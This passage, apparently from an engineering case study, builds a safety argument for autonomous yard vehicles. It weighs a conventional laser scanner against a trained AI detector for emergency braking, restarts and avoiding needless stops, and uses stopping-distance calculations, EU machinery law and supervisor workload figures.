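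The supplier proposes to add a camera with a trained detector and to let the vehicles drive without anyone's approval. The team separates this proposal into three functions (emergency braking, restarting after a stop, and avoiding needless stops) and writes a requirement for each:

- A moving vehicle shall stop before it touches a person.
- A vehicle shall restart only when nobody is on it or in its way.
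- Restarts shall take up no more than 30% of a supervisor's time.

The company chose the 30% limit so that the supervisor has time to answer alerts and look properly before each restart.

### Is a 4-metre range realistic?

The figure matches a scanner on the market, the *outdoorScan3* from the German sensor manufacturer SICK. Its product page gives a protective field of 4 metres and a safety integrity level of 2 (SIL 2). It also has a warning field of up to 40 metres, which can trigger a light or a horn. In the operating manual, *outdoorScan3* (2023), SICK forbids using the warning field for safety. Another scanner, described in SICK's *Safety beyond limits* (2021), has a protective field of 9 metres, but the team would need proof that it works in rain and fog.

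The vehicle's stopping distance is:

> 2.78 × 0.5 + 2.78² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.39 + 1.93 = 3.32 metres

This is less than 4 metres, but the manufacturer requires several supplements. The data sheet in SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022) gives 65 millimetres for measurement tolerance and 350 for errors caused by reflectors, which the yard's lorries have. The manual also requires a supplement of up to 150 millimetres because the scanner detects a leg above the foot, and the foot sticks out in front. The accident insurers at DGUV, who studied mistakes in sizing such fields, also tell users to apply the manufacturer's supplement.

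With these supplements, the vehicle needs 3.89 metres. The remaining 11 centimetres have to cover worn brakes and slippery ground, and a braking loss of about 6% would use them up. If the field is too short, SICK tells users to reduce the speed. On ice that halves braking, the vehicle would have to stay below 7.8 km/h. In fog with visibility under 50 metres, SICK recommends a field no longer than 2 metres, which would limit the speed to about 5.7 km/h. The yard manager can set these limits according to the weather, so they don't require AI.

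### Emergency braking

The scanner meets the braking requirement within these speed limits, so the team has no reason to use AI for it. The brakes and the controller also have to reach the integrity level that the risk assessment requires.

The team next asks whether a person could approve each stop. Braking itself takes 1.93 metres, so the vehicle has to start braking within:

> (4 − 1.93) ÷ 2.78 = 0.74 seconds

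The supplements reduce this time budget to 0.54 seconds. The vehicle itself reacts in 0.5 seconds, which just fits. A remote supervisor needs about 1.8 seconds, 0.3 for the link and 1.5 to respond, and the vehicle would travel 5 metres in that time.

Before concluding that braking must be autonomous, the team looks for a way to have a supervisor approve each stop. If the vehicles drove at 4.7 km/h, a supervisor who always responded in 1.5 seconds could approve the stops in time. But some responses will be slower, and allowing for a 4-second response would reduce the speed to 2.5 km/h, less than half of walking pace. The team can't use the warning field to alert the supervisor earlier either. The supervisor would also spend much of each hour looking at other vehicles.

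The law leads to the same result. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform the safety functions itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone, carry devices such as the scanner that detect people and obstacles, or both.

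Emergency braking must therefore be autonomous, and it uses conventional logic. An unnecessary stop does little harm at this speed if the load is secure and the vehicle behind keeps its distance.

### Restarting after a stop

A stationary vehicle can wait, so the argument from time doesn't apply to restarting. The team still has to check that a person's approval adds some protection. In this yard it does, because dock staff sometimes climb onto a vehicle to straighten the load. The scanner covers a horizontal plane about 15 centimetres above the ground, so it can't detect them. It also has only a 275-degree field of view, which leaves a gap behind the vehicle.

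SICK allows a protective device to reset itself only if nobody can be in the danger area without triggering it, or if the operator has made sure in some other way that the area is empty. A second scanner at the back would cover the area behind the vehicle, but it wouldn't detect a person on the load. The yard therefore still requires human approval for a restart. The supervisor resets the scanner, then restarts the vehicle with a separate command.

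The European Union allows a remote restart only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The control room therefore needs camera images of the load, the ground around the vehicle and the route ahead. Checking them takes the supervisor 40 seconds per restart, even with the best display the team could build.

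### Avoiding needless stops

Each vehicle stops 6 times an hour, usually for a pallet, a parked trolley or a person who is already walking away. The ten vehicles need 60 restarts an hour, which would keep one supervisor busy for 40 minutes of each hour (67% of the time), more than twice the limit.

The team compares two ways of reducing the stops. With rule-based tracking, a program follows objects at longer range and slows the vehicle early if its path is likely to cross an object's, so the object has often gone by the time the vehicle arrives. A trained detector can also recognise what the object is, so the vehicle might take another lane if it is a pallet, for example, and wait if it is a person about to cross. Tracking reduces the stops to 4 per vehicle per hour, and the detector reduces them to 2.

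| Arrangement | Stops per vehicle per hour | Supervisors | Time each spends on restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| Scanner only | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Rule-based tracking | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| Rule-based tracking | 4 | 2 | 22% |
| Trained detector | 2 | 1 | 22% |

Rule-based tracking with two supervisors gives each of them the same workload as the detector gives a single supervisor. The team would miss this alternative if it compared only the options with one supervisor. Two supervisors also cope better with busy moments. By the queueing formula used for the hospital's nurses, both would be busy at about 8% of stops, whereas a single supervisor would be busy at 22%. A second supervisor can also cover for a colleague who is ill.

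The case for AI therefore rests on cost. Suppose a second supervisor costs €60,000 a year and the tracking program €30,000 in total, which makes €330,000 over five years. The detector costs €250,000 over the same period, including data collection, assessment and fresh tests after updates. It saves €80,000, and the claim in the safety case should say so:

> The trained detector meets the workload limit for €80,000 less over five years than rule-based tracking with a second supervisor.

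A claim that the yard "needs AI for safe operation" would be false. The company may still choose the cheaper option if it leaves no more risk than the other. Whether it meets that condition depends on what the detector is allowed to change.

### A design trap: letting the detector cancel a stop

The most effective way to avoid needless stops is to let the detector override the scanner. If the scanner picks up an object and the detector classifies it as a plastic bag, the vehicle keeps going. Unlike tracking, this could also prevent stops caused by rain or leaves.

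But the detector would then decide whether the vehicle brakes for a person. Suppose 3 of the 60 stops an hour are for someone actually in the way, which makes 6,000 genuine stops in a year of 2,000 working hours. A detector that wrongly cancels only 1 in 1,000 of them would let a vehicle drive on towards a person six times a year. To support a limit of one wrong cancellation in ten years, the company would need about 180,000 genuine stops without an error, which would take 30 years to collect in this yard.

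SICK suggests manually bypassing the safety system in poor weather, where the rules permit it and a trained person monitors the operation. A detector that cancels stops would bypass the system automatically, without anyone monitoring the operation.

The supplier might still describe the detector as an efficiency feature because its purpose is to save time, and this description matters in law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, states in a recital that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation or efficiency. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function partly by its effect, as one that serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. The team should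 judge the detector by its effect too, because the safety claim depends on the detector if its error can stop the brakes from working.

That would make the project much harder to approve. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) examines a trained model that detects people and is used as a safety component. Wolny, Vock and colleagues don't count a model that stops learning before delivery as "self-evolving", but conclude that it may still need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard covers it. They also found no detailed published safety case for AI in machinery, so the company would have had few examples to work from.

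In the safer design, the detector can only slow or reroute the vehicle. The scanner still controls braking, so if the detector misses someone, the vehicle stops as it would have without the detector.

Slowing prevents stops because a slower vehicle needs a shorter protective field. At 5 km/h, the field can shrink from almost 4 metres to 1.74 metres, so a trolley 2 metres ahead no longer triggers a stop while the vehicle turns away. But if the detector's command selected the shorter field, a fault could shrink the field while the vehicle was still travelling at 10 km/h. The field must therefore depend on the measured wheel speed, through a circuit that the detector can't influence.

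Rerouting needs its own hazard analysis. Adler and Klaes give open work yards, with cyclists and many other moving objects, as an example of where an evasive manoeuvre may be unsafe because the engineers didn't foresee some kind of object. A turn also changes the area the scanner must cover. SICK warns that a person may already be standing in the new field when the scanner switches to it, so the switch must happen before the vehicle endangers anyone there. To address these hazards, the team allows only lanes it has checked in advance and makes the vehicle slow down before it turns. It must also check whether a forklift could run into the back of a vehicle that slows unexpectedly.

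### The argument before review

The team can now fill in the four claims for each function.

| Claim | Emergency braking | Restarting | Avoiding needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The need is real | People cross the vehicles' routes | Staff climb onto stationary vehicles | Restarts take 67% of one supervisor's time |
| AI is justified | No; the scanner meets the requirement | No; nobody has proposed it | Yes, but only because it costs less |
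| The degree of autonomy is justified | Yes; braking must start within 0.74 seconds, and a person needs 1.8 | Human approval stays, because a stationary vehicle can wait | Yes; approving every change of speed or lane would add to the workload |
| The remaining oversight is effective | The argument doesn't rely on a person to brake | Supervisors detect a dummy on the load in at least 90% of tests | The scanner stops the vehicle if the detector is wrong |

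The 90% in the restart column has to be checked during normal shifts because, even with the detector, the supervisor approves 20 restarts an hour, almost all of them with nobody on the vehicle. The company has to place the dummy on vehicles without warning the supervisors and count how often they notice it before approving the restart. The vehicle must remain blocked during the test.

### Two defeaters

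**The person keeps walking.** A reviewer notices that SICK, when calculating the field for vehicles, assumes that a person recognises the danger and stands still. The vehicle takes 1.89 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3 metres in that time, so the two would need 6.3 metres between them even without the supplements. With only 4 metres, the vehicle would still be moving at about 6.7 km/h when it hit the person. This rebuts the claim that the scanner is sufficient at 10 km/h throughout the yard.

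The team narrows the claim so that vehicles may travel at 10 km/h only on lanes with a rail that keeps pedestrians out, and at no more than 5.5 km/h wherever people can walk towards them. At 5.5 km/h, the stopping distance, the distance the person walks and the supplements add up to 3.94 metres. If the slower stretches make up 200 metres of a one-kilometre trip, the trip takes about seven minutes instead of six. Protecting someone who steps out from behind a lorry right in front of the vehicle requires a separate measure, such as a barrier at the corner, because neither the scanner nor a camera can detect a person through the lorry.

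The case for autonomous braking still holds after this change. The person and the vehicle now both close the gap, so the time budget at the lower speed is still only about half a second. The supplier could argue that a longer-range detector would save the extra minute, but the vehicle's safety at 10 km/h would then depend on the detector.

The figure of 2 stops an hour may be too low, because the team counted the stops during eight dry weeks in summer. SICK lists rain, snow, fog, spray, insects and leaves among the things that can stop a vehicle when nobody is there. It expects 99% availability in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, but only with suitable settings. The detector can't prevent stops with these causes, because it has no authority to cancel them.

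One supervisor can handle 2.7 stops per vehicle per hour before reaching the 30% workload limit, and two can handle 5.4. One extra stop per vehicle per hour would raise the workload to 33% with the detector and one supervisor, which is over the limit, but only to 28% with tracking and two supervisors. The detector is cheaper, but it tolerates a smaller increase in stops.

The team repeats the trial in winter, with the new speed limits, and finds an average of 2.5 stops an hour with the detector. At that rate the supervisor is busy 28% of the time, which just meets the workload limit. Because some doubt remains, the team adds a condition that the company must bring in a second supervisor if the average exceeds 2.7 stops an hour in any month. The €80,000 saving would pay for 16 months of that person's work, after which the detector would no longer be the cheaper option.

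### The verdicts

| Function | Technology | Prior approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Conventional scanner | None | Accept, with a limit of 5.5 km/h where people can walk towards a vehicle and lower limits for ice and fog. Reject the proposal to use AI. |
| Restarting | Conventional controls and cameras | The supervisor approves every restart | Accept if supervisors pass the dummy tests. Reject automatic restart while people can climb onto the load. |
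| Avoiding needless stops | Trained detector | None for slowing or taking a checked lane | Accept on grounds of cost, provided that the detector can't cancel a stop or change the protective field. Reopen the claim about AI if the average exceeds 2.7 stops an hour. |
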